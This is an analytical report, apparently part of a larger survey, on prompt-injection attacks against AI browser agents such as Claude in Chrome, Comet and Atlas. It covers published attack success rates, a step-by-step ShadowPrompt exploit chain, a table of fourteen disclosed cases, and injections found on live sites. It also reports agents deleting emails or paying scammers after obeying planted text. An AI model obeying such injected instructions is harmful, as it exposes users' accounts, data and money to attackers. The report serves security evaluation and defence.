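Anthropic tested the extension on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Before Anthropic added new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked the recipient to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene" and said this needed no further confirmation. While processing the inbox, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. With the safeguards on, it recognised the email as likely phishing and did not act on it.

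The safeguards lowered the overall rate to 11.2%. They included new standing instructions about sensitive data, a block on financial sites and some other risky categories, and early classifiers (programs that look for suspicious instructions or unusual requests for data). Anthropic pointed out that 11.2% was lower than the rate for its older Computer Use tool, which worked from the user's screen without a browser interface.

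Anthropic also tested four types of browser-specific attack, including hidden form fields and instructions in a page's address or tab title. It was therefore testing for instructions in addresses about three months before Cato published HashJack. The new safeguards cut the success rate across the four types from 35.7% to 0%, but Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it tested. If there were 14, for example, 35.7% would be five successes, and a result of zero would still be consistent with a true rate of almost 20%.

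### Willison's objection and the case for a pilot

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He praised Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the risks, but could not imagine releasing such a product without completely reliable protection.

Anthropic measured the figure in an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude acted without asking, and most people would not have used the extension that way. By default, users had to grant access to each site, and Claude asked before buying, publishing or sharing personal data. An attack that fooled the model might still have failed when the user saw the request. Willison gave this little weight because he thought ordinary users can't be expected to make good decisions about such risks. The figure could also have been too low, because a real attacker would revise an attack that Claude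 resisted, and Anthropic doesn't describe doing so with any of its 123 cases.

Anthropic agreed that the extension wasn't ready for general release. It argued for a pilot because internal tests can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the ways malicious content appears in practice. It asked for volunteers whose computers weren't used for anything safety-critical, and advised them to keep Claude away from financial, legal and medical sites. It wanted failure rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release.

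A pilot with 1,000 users limits the harm an attack can do. Anthropic may also learn little about attackers from it, because they have no reason to write injections for so few people. Its next results, in November, came from laboratory tests and did not include a count of attacks on pilot users. The company later listed real-world monitoring as one source of the attacks it trains Claude to resist, but outsiders can't tell how much the pilot contributed.

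### The November 2025 results

On 24 November Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan, citing tests with its automated attacker, which combined known techniques. Attacks on its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 8.0% of the time without added safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from the August launch and 1.4% with improved ones. Each figure came from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% means about 30 to 45 successful attacks.

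The August rate of 11.2% and the November rate of 1.4% came from different tests, so the fall between them doesn't measure progress. Results depended heavily on the test. The launch safeguards halved the attack success rate in August, but against the November attacker they lowered it only from 13.8% to 10.7% for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and made almost no difference for Opus 4.5.

Comparisons within the November test are more reliable. Anthropic found that the improved safeguards lowered Sonnet 4's failure rate to 2.0%, nearly as low as Opus 4.5's. Most of the improvement therefore came from the software around the model. Anthropic had improved the classifiers that scan untrusted content and changed how it steered Claude after they flagged content. It had also trained Claude on simulated web pages containing injections, rewarding it for refusing to follow them.

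Anthropic opened the extension to all paid plans on 18 December, less than four months after the pilot began. It cited months of real-world testing but gave no new failure rate.

### How Opus 4.5 scored both 1.4% and 16.7%

In 2026 Anthropic removed the beta label. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says that no attack in the company's original evaluation succeeded against its newest models, even without classifiers. Because that evaluation could no longer show which new model was safer, Anthropic replaced it with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. It also tested the old Opus 4.5 against the new attacks.

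| Attacks on Opus 4.5 | Model alone | With the best safeguards of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker combining known techniques | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Professional red-teamers' attacks | 17.6% | 16.7% |

With safeguards, the failure rate was about twelve times higher on the new attacks than on the known ones. The model's own failure rate slightly more than doubled, but the larger change was in the safeguards. They had stopped more than four-fifths of the known attacks that would otherwise have worked, but only about one in twenty of the new ones.

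Anthropic also changed its grading between the two tests. The model that graded the November results was no longer available, so the company used a more capable grading system and checked successful attacks by hand. It says this produced fewer false positives, which should have lowered the rate. It also turned on extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. In Anthropic's other injection tests, thinking has sometimes reduced failures sharply and sometimes slightly increased them. Neither change is likely to explain a twelvefold rise, so the remaining explanation is the attacks themselves.

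The November classifiers had probably learned to recognise the kinds of techniques the automated attacker combined. Anthropic wrote that month that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. The 1.4% figure was accurate for known techniques, but a customer deciding whether to install the extension could easily have read it as the chance that any attack would work.

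Red-teamers keep the attacks that work and discard the rest, so the 16.7% isn't the true rate either. Both figures leave out attacks the model never encountered, for instance because it took a different route through the site. Neither measures the risk of an hour's browsing, which depends mostly on how many pages contain an attack.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September with Claude Fable 5.1, gives a cleaner example from tests of coding agents. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios, then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same scenarios, the success rate against Claude Opus 5 rose from 2.7% to 90.9% without injection detectors, and from 0.4% to 18.2% with them. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong because it was trained on the scenarios used for scoring. Still, Opus 5 had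 not changed between the tests, and the earlier result alone would have made it seem almost immune.

Attacks are also more likely to succeed when they are repeated. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model controlled a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack worked 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one attack worked 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. If each attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have worked, so some scenarios must have resisted the attacker much better than others.

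Opus 4.6 also did badly on one set of browser attacks. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results for the later model Mythos Preview, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 80.4% of cases without safeguards and 7.4% with them. Against Mythos Preview, they succeeded in one of 148 cases without safeguards and in none with them. Opus 4.6's rate with safeguards was well above November's 1.4%, and by then the extension was available to every paying customer. This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.5, because Anthropic had tested the older model on different attacks.

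### Results with all safeguards

By general availability, the extension had two main layers of protection around the model. Detectors that Anthropic calls probes scan the content of pages and emails Claude opens and warn it about likely injections. A separate classifier then compares each action with the user's request before Claude carries it out, and blocks any that don't match. Brave had recommended a similar check after its first attack on Comet. With both layers on, none of the red-teamers' attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

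The September system card reports a similar test with 110 browser environments, none of which had appeared in training. The attacker made ten attempts in each, and a program checked whether the injection had achieved its goal.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments where any attempt succeeded, no safeguards | Successful attempts, all safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
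| Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

The 0.09% is a single success in 1,100 attempts. Anthropic says that every successful attack was in a low-severity scenario.

Most of Fable 5.1's failures without safeguards occurred after a separate protection switched the session to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's software makes this switch when a request looks as if it could help with hacking or biological weapons. It did so in 16% of the attempts, which accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in about one in six of the sessions that switched to Opus 4.8, and in less than 1% of those that stayed with Fable 5.1. The attacks may have worked particularly well on Opus 4.8, because the testers had first developed them against the closely related Opus 4.7.

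The zeros are also limited evidence of security because the testers did not revise the attacks to get past the newer models or the full set of safeguards. Anthropic warns in the same document that fixed collections of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". It used adaptive attackers for coding and for controlling a computer's screen, but not for browsing. Even for attacks of the same kind, zero failures in 110 environments would be consistent with failures in up to about 2.7% of similar environments.

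*BrowseSafe++* comes closest to an outside check. It tested Sonnet 5, the model with the best score without safeguards in Anthropic's table, against a program that revised its injections and eventually succeeded on about 31% of tasks. The agents in that study did not have Anthropic's probes or action classifier, so the result doesn't contradict the zero. Measuring how well those layers resist a persistent attacker would require running such a program against the complete product.

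The Decoder had suggested that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers, after Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The same article reported a 2.0% failure rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark covering coding, other tools and computer use. By September, Anthropic had reported a rate of 4.8% for Opus 5 on a version of that benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, though it had also changed how it ran the models.

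Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* tells users that the risk is "not zero" and strongly advises against using the extension for financial accounts, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data. This advice is in tension with the general-availability announcement, which promotes the extension for internal company dashboards and vendor portals, using the customer's existing logins.

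The help page also gives an attack success rate of less than 0.08% for Opus 4.8, from tests that combine techniques known to work. That description matches the easier kind of test, which produced the 1.4% rate for Opus 4.5. A rate from the professional red-teamers' set would be more useful to customers looking for safety advice.

The default settings have become less restrictive as the results have improved. In August 2025, acting without approval was an experimental option that Anthropic didn't recommend. In the version of the side panel that most plans now use, Claude approves actions it considers safe and stops only when something looks risky. The extension now asks before opening financial sites instead of blocking them. Users can switch back to approving actions themselves, but those who keep the default depend more on the action classifier than the pilot's users did.

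None of these rates covers ordinary fraud, such as a fake shop with no planted instructions. The September figures also predate Anthropic's newest model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a November system card with a section on prompt injection.

### ShadowPrompt and other outside research

Outsiders have also tested the extension, and Cato's HashJack attack failed against it. After the December expansion, Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* mapped the ways an attacker might reach the agent and described the product as closer to a new kind of browser than to an extension.

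Koi Security, a company that monitors browser extensions for businesses, found a more serious problem, which it named ShadowPrompt. Any website a user visited could send Claude a request that the extension treated as the user's own, with no further action by the user.

The weakness began with a feature for introducing new users to the product. To run a demonstration, a page on Anthropic's site could send the extension a prompt, which Claude would then carry out. The extension accepted such prompts from any subdomain of claude.ai. One subdomain hosted CAPTCHA software from another company, Arkose Labs. Koi's researcher, Oren Yomtov, tried earlier version numbers in its address and found an outdated copy still online. The attack used that copy:

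1. The attacker's page loads the old CAPTCHA software in an invisible frame.
2. The page sends it replacement text for the puzzle. The software doesn't check who sent the text and displays it as HTML, which allows a script hidden in the text to run.
3. The script is now running on a claude.ai subdomain, so the extension accepts its message.
4. The extension gives the attacker's prompt to Claude as a request from the user.

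Koi demonstrated an attack that stole a token, a piece of data that gives lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. It says an attacker could also have sent emails or copied the victim's conversations with Claude. The extension was supposed to ask before sharing personal data. Koi reports that no permission request appeared, but doesn't say which permission setting it used.

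Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, eight days after Anthropic opened the extension to all paid plans. Anthropic confirmed the flaw the next day and released a fix on 15 January that made the extension accept prompts only from claude.ai itself. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions of the extension were still at risk while the CAPTCHA software remained vulnerable. Arkose Labs fixed the CAPTCHA software on 19 February, and Koi confirmed five days later that the attack no longer worked. The Hacker News (2026) reported the flaw in March.

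The process took 60 days, about half as long as Perplexity needed for HashJack or Zenity's calendar attack. The first repair was also easier to verify than a change to a model, because an exact check on the sender's address either accepts a message or rejects it. Koi saw the new version reject messages from other origins with an error.

The flaws were in the extension's code and the CAPTCHA software, not in the model. As in CometJacking, the attacker's prompt reached the model already labelled as the user's. Anthropic's published tests could not have caught this, because they put the attacks in pages, emails, URLs and tab titles and measured whether Claude obeyed them. A conventional code review could have caught it, as Hacktron's had caught a similar flaw in Comet's extension. The later action classifier would be a weak defence, since it checks Claude's actions against a request that the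 attacker wrote. It might still block an action that looked dangerous in itself.

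## What the cases show about testing before release

The table lists the main attacks of July to December 2025, in the order in which researchers reported or published them.

| Case | How the attack entered | What the user had to do | What the researchers achieved | Maker's first verdict | Time to confirmed fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comment (Comet) | Comment on a page | Ask for a summary | Took over a Perplexity account | Accepted | None: passed a test after 19 days, then failed a later one |
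| HashJack (Comet) | End of a web address | Open a link, then ask a question | Leaked account data | "Not Applicable" | 111 days |
| Extension hijack (Comet) | Script on a Perplexity subdomain | Click a link | Read a Gmail inbox | Accepted | 1 day |
| Fake shop (Comet) | Ordinary shop page | Ask for a watch | Got a payment in some runs | None published | Unconfirmed |
| Page visit (Fellou) | Visible page text | Ask the agent to open a page | Leaked an email's subject line | None published | Unconfirmed |
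| CometJacking (Comet) | Parameters of a link | Click the link | Copied emails and calendar invitations | "Not Applicable" | Unconfirmed |
| Upgrade notice (Comet) | Hidden text in a Google document | Ask for a summary | Displayed a fake payment link | "Not Applicable" | Unconfirmed |
| Screenshot (Comet) | Faint text in an image | Take a screenshot and ask about it | Leaked an email address | None published | Unconfirmed |
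| Page summary (Opera Neon) | Invisible page text | Ask for a summary | Leaked an email address | "Not Applicable" | 7 days |
| Calendar invitation (Comet) | Event description | Ask the agent to accept a meeting | Copied a local file | Accepted | 114 days |
| Malformed address (Atlas) | Text in the address box | Paste a string and press Enter | Opened a website | None published | Unconfirmed |
| Tainted Memories (ChatGPT) | Forged request from a web page | Click a link | Planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory | None published | Unconfirmed |
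| Local programs (Comet) | Script on a Perplexity page | Install a malicious extension | Ran ransomware | "Entirely false" | Perplexity disabled the interface on an unknown date |
| ShadowPrompt (Claude for Chrome) | Script on a claude.ai subdomain | Visit a page | Stole access to a Google account | Accepted | 60 days |

Only five of the fourteen cases have a dated fix that nobody has since reported breaking. Most of the attacks that relied on the model obeying a stranger's text have no confirmed fix, while the quickest fix was to ordinary software, Comet's extension. Nine of the cases involve Comet, but that is weak evidence that it was the least secure product, because it launched more than three months before Atlas and researchers had longer to attack it.

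### What the makers' tests could have missed

The cases can show what a test would have needed to include to catch these flaws, but they rarely show whether a company ran such a test, because most of the makers never published what they tested.

Perplexity had the clearest warning. Trail of Bits' audit, done before Comet launched, used a page summary to reach the user's Gmail, and Brave did the same after the launch. The audit's fake CAPTCHA also reappeared in Guardio's download test. Both weaknesses had already been found, so the problem was probably how Perplexity checked its repairs, though it may have run retests that it hasn't described. Later repairs also failed. Zenity bypassed Comet's block on local file addresses after four days. Anthropic added permission requests to its Chrome extension on 6 May 2026, and LayerX bypassed them within three hours by forcing the extension into its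 "Act without asking" mode, according to AI Central's *Open Sesame*. Rerunning the original exploit would probably not have exposed either of these later weaknesses.

CometJacking, HashJack, ShadowPrompt and the malformed address in Atlas all worked because the makers had trusted the channel through which the text arrived, so testing with a larger set of malicious pages would not have helped. To find such flaws, a tester has to list every channel through which text reaches the model and ask who could have written that text. Anthropic reported testing several of these channels before release, but not the one behind ShadowPrompt.

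Guardio's fake shop and fake Wells Fargo email needed no hidden instructions. The failure rates that OpenAI and Anthropic published cover planted instructions but not this kind of fraud, though the companies may have tested for it privately. Perplexity evidently meant Comet to stop before some purchases, but it hasn't said how often it checked whether Comet did.

Some tests probably stopped too early or relied on a fixed set of attacks. The Neon attack worked about one time in ten for Opera's staff, Comet accepted the fourth version of a phishing page, and one of the audit's exploits worked only when its spelling mistakes were left in. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted nearly all of a set of known techniques but did much worse against new ones. Makers could have adapted an existing method, as Wang and colleagues did with TAP, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites each injection into several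 candidates. Opera hasn't published enough about its tests of Neon to show which of these mistakes it made.

The extension hijack, SquareX's route to local programs, Tainted Memories and ShadowPrompt were conventional flaws in new components. Testing the model would not have revealed them, because the fault was in which pages could send it commands or write to its memory. This type of flaw persisted into 2026. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome that a malicious extension could manipulate. Each maker had added a powerful new component to a browser whose other parts could already communicate with it.

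Four valid reports in the table were first marked "Not Applicable": HashJack, CometJacking, ActiveFence's upgrade notice and Brave's attack on Neon. These rejections came after release, so they aren't failures of pre-release testing, but they matter to a company that releases early and expects to learn from outsiders, which can't work if its staff reject valid reports. A reviewer who tries an attack once, from a paid account, can easily reject one that works one time in ten or only on free accounts. Accepting a report doesn't guarantee a repair. All six products that LayerX tested with its BioShocking game leaked data, and most of the makers had not fixed the problem by the end of June 2026, as Horne (2026) reported in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*.

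### Does a flaw found after launch prove poor testing?

When outsiders find a flaw after launch, the company may not have looked for it, may have looked and missed it, or may have known about the weakness and released the product anyway. Anthropic had measured an 11.2% attack success rate before giving its extension to the first users, and OpenAI had published a 33% failure rate on one kind of data theft for the predecessor of Atlas's agent. More testing would have given both companies a more precise estimate of a risk they had already accepted, but whether they should have accepted it is a separate question from how well they tested.

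Researchers also publish successful attacks but rarely report unsuccessful ones, so the number of disclosures isn't enough to determine how often an agent fails or which product is safest.

But a working exploit shows that a flaw exists, however many attempts failed first, and criminals can make just as many attempts. Some of the reports also include failures: HashJack didn't work on Atlas or Claude for Chrome, and ActiveFence's attack didn't work on Comet's Pro accounts. Wang and colleagues went further, running every pairing in their benchmark and reporting all the results. Atlas leaked the data in about two-thirds of the runs. Selection can also make the record look too favourable. Trail of Bits didn't name the products it attacked in its 2026 study because their makers had declined coordinated disclosure, so those successes don't count against any particular browser.

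Commercial bias is a fair worry because Brave makes a competing browser, and LayerX, Guardio, Zenity, SquareX, Cato and Koi all sell security products or services. The bias shows in their writing. LayerX called Atlas users "up to 90% more exposed", but its calculation doesn't support that claim. Zenity described an attack as "zero-click" although the user had to ask Comet to handle an invitation. Readers should discount the adjectives and the predictions of emptied bank accounts.

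The exploits are harder to discount because the makers confirmed many of them. Opera reproduced Brave's attack, Microsoft confirmed HashJack, and Perplexity reversed three of its own rejections. Academic researchers, who may prefer a striking result but don't profit if users switch to Brave, have found similar weaknesses. The University of Washington announced that attackers could get around the same-origin policy in four of the seven browsers its team studied, and that the team had a working attack on one of them. David Kohlbrenner, who co-wrote the study, concluded that browser agents "aren't ready for the public", as quoted in Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*. The failure rates published by OpenAI and Anthropic are perhaps the best answer to the charge of bias, since both companies had a strong incentive to publish lower ones.

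Opera raised a different objection when it rated the Neon attack as low risk, partly because it worked only 10% of the time. A low success rate matters little to an attacker who targets many people, and some attacks work far more often. In Hossen's main evaluation, text on a page got undefended agents to approve access that the user's task had never mentioned, and it worked in every run. That attack needed only one button press or form submission. Longer attacks can fail at more points. If an attack has six steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole attack works about 53% of the time.

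The testers are harder to blame because the attack rarely worked. Someone who tried Brave's text on Neon five times and saw the attack fail each time would have tested in good faith and still missed the flaw. But this only partly excuses Opera, because repeating a software test takes little effort and Opera chose how many times to run it.

All software has flaws that people find after release, so a fairer test of a company's care is how much it would have needed to know in advance to catch them. Perplexity had the audit's exploits three months before launch. Opera released Neon about six weeks after Brave published a very similar attack on Comet, and trying a rival's published flaw on one's own product is close to the least a security team can do. HashJack, by contrast, depended on a new idea. OpenAI's automated attacker took until December to find kinds of attack that the company's staff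 and hired testers had missed, so those attacks are very weak evidence of how good the October launch tests were.

A programmer can usually fix an ordinary bug for good, but Schneier points out that there are endless prompt injections and no way to block them as a class. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, Zenity showed at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a year after Brave's first report, that an email, a calendar invitation or a link could make five AI browsing products act against their users. The five were Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. Their makers tested them in very different ways, so at least part of the problem lies in their shared design.

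The argument that testing was poor is therefore strong for Comet's summaries and for Neon. It's reasonable for Comet's access to local files, which reviewers could have questioned from the design alone. It's weak for HashJack and the attacks that OpenAI's program discovered.

### Attempts on the open web, and the missing victims

People had begun planting instructions for AI on real websites by late 2025. Most of the instructions researchers have found are crude, and many aren't criminal.

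Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion pages a month, for instructions aimed at AI. It used software to find familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI" and a Gemini model to assess whether each one was out of place on its page, and then people checked the results. Many of the instructions were pranks, such as an order to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted better summaries or a higher ranking, and others wanted to keep AI away. One tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

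A few injections were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but they looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google found little sign that anyone used the data theft techniques researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the starting number, so the rise could amount to very few pages.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. A few recurring templates accounted for most of the injections, and about 70% were in parts of the HTML that a browser doesn't display. The researchers then ran 5,200 experiments on 13 models. Smaller models reading plain text obeyed most often, up to 8% of the time. Keeping the page's structure lowered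 the rate.

The low frequency of injections is a problem for detectors as well as for attackers. If one page in 100,000 contained an injection, a detector with the error rates in the original BrowseSafe paper would raise more than 2,000 false alarms for each injection it caught. The pages people visit may have more or fewer injections than the average page.

Unit 42 looked at similar evidence and drew a more alarming conclusion, that attackers were "actively" weaponising the method. It described twelve live cases in March 2026. Separate pages contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes, make a donation and send $5,000 through PayPal. The most elaborate case was a scam advertisement for military glasses, which contained 24 injections aimed at AI systems that review adverts. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a reviewing system in use. It had little information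 on which attacks succeeded, so it rated severity by what the attacker wanted. Its list includes a page with instructions for AI to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that detect these attacks.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani, describes ten live examples that Forcepoint, another security company, published in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw signs that some of the people writing the injections were sharing tools.

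Ordinary businesses have used the route that CometJacking exploited. In February 2026 Microsoft reported more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The button opens the user's assistant through a link containing a request that also tells it to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant obeys, it stores the note in its memory, which can bias later recommendations, much as in Tainted Memories. Microsoft also found free tools that help companies do this. This is probably the most commercially developed of these methods, although its goal is advertising rather than theft.

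The best evidence that criminals want to use AI agents to steal money came from the security company Zscaler in July 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that Zscaler found. In one, a fake documentation page for a Python software library included text claiming that AI coding agents had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, with instructions for paying in cryptocurrency. In the other, a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, included text telling agents that it was the authoritative site. The criminals had raised both sites' search rankings so that agents would find them. Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 models, and four of them paid for the key. Two others classified the fake DeBank as legitimate, but none did when they had the real site for comparison.

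Those payments took place in Zscaler's tests. None of these researchers identifies anyone who lost money or data to a hijacked browsing agent. PointGuard AI, a security vendor, scored a set of attacks on AI browsers in *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* and noted that they had no "confirmed active exploitation". CBS News' report of AI bots steering shoppers to fake shops may be closer to real harm, but it describes ordinary fraud in which the bots recommended shops rather than following an attacker's instructions.

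Incident databases need careful reading. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that uses AI to classify news stories. Its entry *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* classifies the Atlas story as a hazard, with no specific harm reported, but labels a few of the news articles about it as incidents. In at least one case, the classifier seems to have treated the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration as one that an agent had really sent.

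The absence of known victims is only moderately reassuring. Web crawls don't cover inboxes, calendars or most social media, which is where Brave, Zenity and OpenAI's automated attacker put their instructions. A search for stock phrases would also miss instructions in ordinary language, such as an invitation that says the "Yes" button is broken. A victim may never find out, because a hijacked agent uses the victim's own browser and accounts. The makers could see more than anyone else. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it looks for attacks across its users and can imitate in its own testing the ones it observes, but it didn't say how many it had observed.

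This evidence can easily mislead a company deciding what to test. Most of the injections common on the web in 2025 were jokes, so an agent that resisted them all could have looked safe without being tested against someone who had installed the product and practised attacking it. Google expects the number and quality of attacks to grow, because agents can now do more for an attacker and attackers can use AI to lower their costs.

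### Human and automated testers

In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at discovering creative attacks. Eight months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red found working attacks in far more of a competition's scenarios than the human testers did. The two companies seem to disagree about who should test a browsing agent.

Part of the explanation is that automated testers improved. In 2024, OpenAI held a view much like Anthropic's, writing in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that automated testers often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that didn't work. By December 2025, its automated attacker for Atlas had found strategies that its human testers had not. An early version of GPT-Red then discovered the attacks that pose as the model's own reasoning. These discoveries suggest that people aren't the only creative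 testers. According to OpenAI, the attacks GPT-Red discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 after training.

Anthropic was also comparing people with a weaker program than GPT-Red, one that only combined known techniques. Professional red-teamers later did much better than that program against Opus 4.5, so Anthropic's claim was right about the tools it had. Anthropic's later tests on coding agents with Gray Swan's trained attacker suggest that the claim would no longer hold for every program.

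The companies were also measuring different skills from those needed to find many of these flaws. GPT-Red is given a location and only has to find wording to put there. In seven of the fourteen cases in the table, the hard part was finding a way in that the maker had overlooked, and people found all seven: HashJack, the extension hijack, CometJacking, the malformed address, Tainted Memories, SquareX's local programs and ShadowPrompt. Once Koi's researcher could send prompts to Claude as the user, for example, the attack needed little clever wording.

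Programs may still be able to find new routes. An AI model that reads an extension's code might notice that the extension trusts every subdomain, but neither company has published a comparison of people and programs at that task. On present evidence, a maker gets the most from using programs to try thousands of wordings in every known channel, and people to look for new channels. OpenAI says it will keep using human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red, so the two companies differ less in practice than in their statements.

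### Official guidance

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published its guidance on prompt injection on 8 December 2025, after most of the 2025 disclosures were public. In it, David C advises developers to limit what a successful injection can do and tells security teams to treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after every precaution. A system that can't tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model.

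David C's piece is advice for security professionals, and it sets no acceptable attack success rate or minimum number of test attempts. It follows ETSI TS 104 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in general. David C also warns against filters that block known phrases and against vendors who claim their product can "stop" prompt injection.

David C writes that an injection can do as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. This suggests a simple test that none of the makers reports having run. Before launch, a maker could leave the model out, let a tester choose the agent's commands, and record what the tester can reach from each starting point. Nobody would need to write a clever injection or repeat it 29 times. On Comet, the test should have shown that a request for a page summary could lead to the user's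 Gmail, and that the agent could open files on the user's computer. It would have been much less useful against the fake shop, because a shopping agent has to be able to pay.

The guidance also recommends recording the agent's actions and watching for failures, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right. That fits Zenity's remark that preparing its calendar attack generated a lot of activity. Monitoring helps only if the attacker practises where the agent's maker can see the attempts, which is likely with Comet because its model runs on Perplexity's servers.

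Other official bodies have mostly passed on warnings. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national centre for responding to computer security incidents, alerted companies and the public to BioShocking on 2 July 2026, two days after the first press coverage. Such alerts warn people that a product is at risk but don't require its maker to test it or publish the results.

David C compares the situation to SQL injection, which researchers first described in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them, and safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave as companies add language models to most of their applications.
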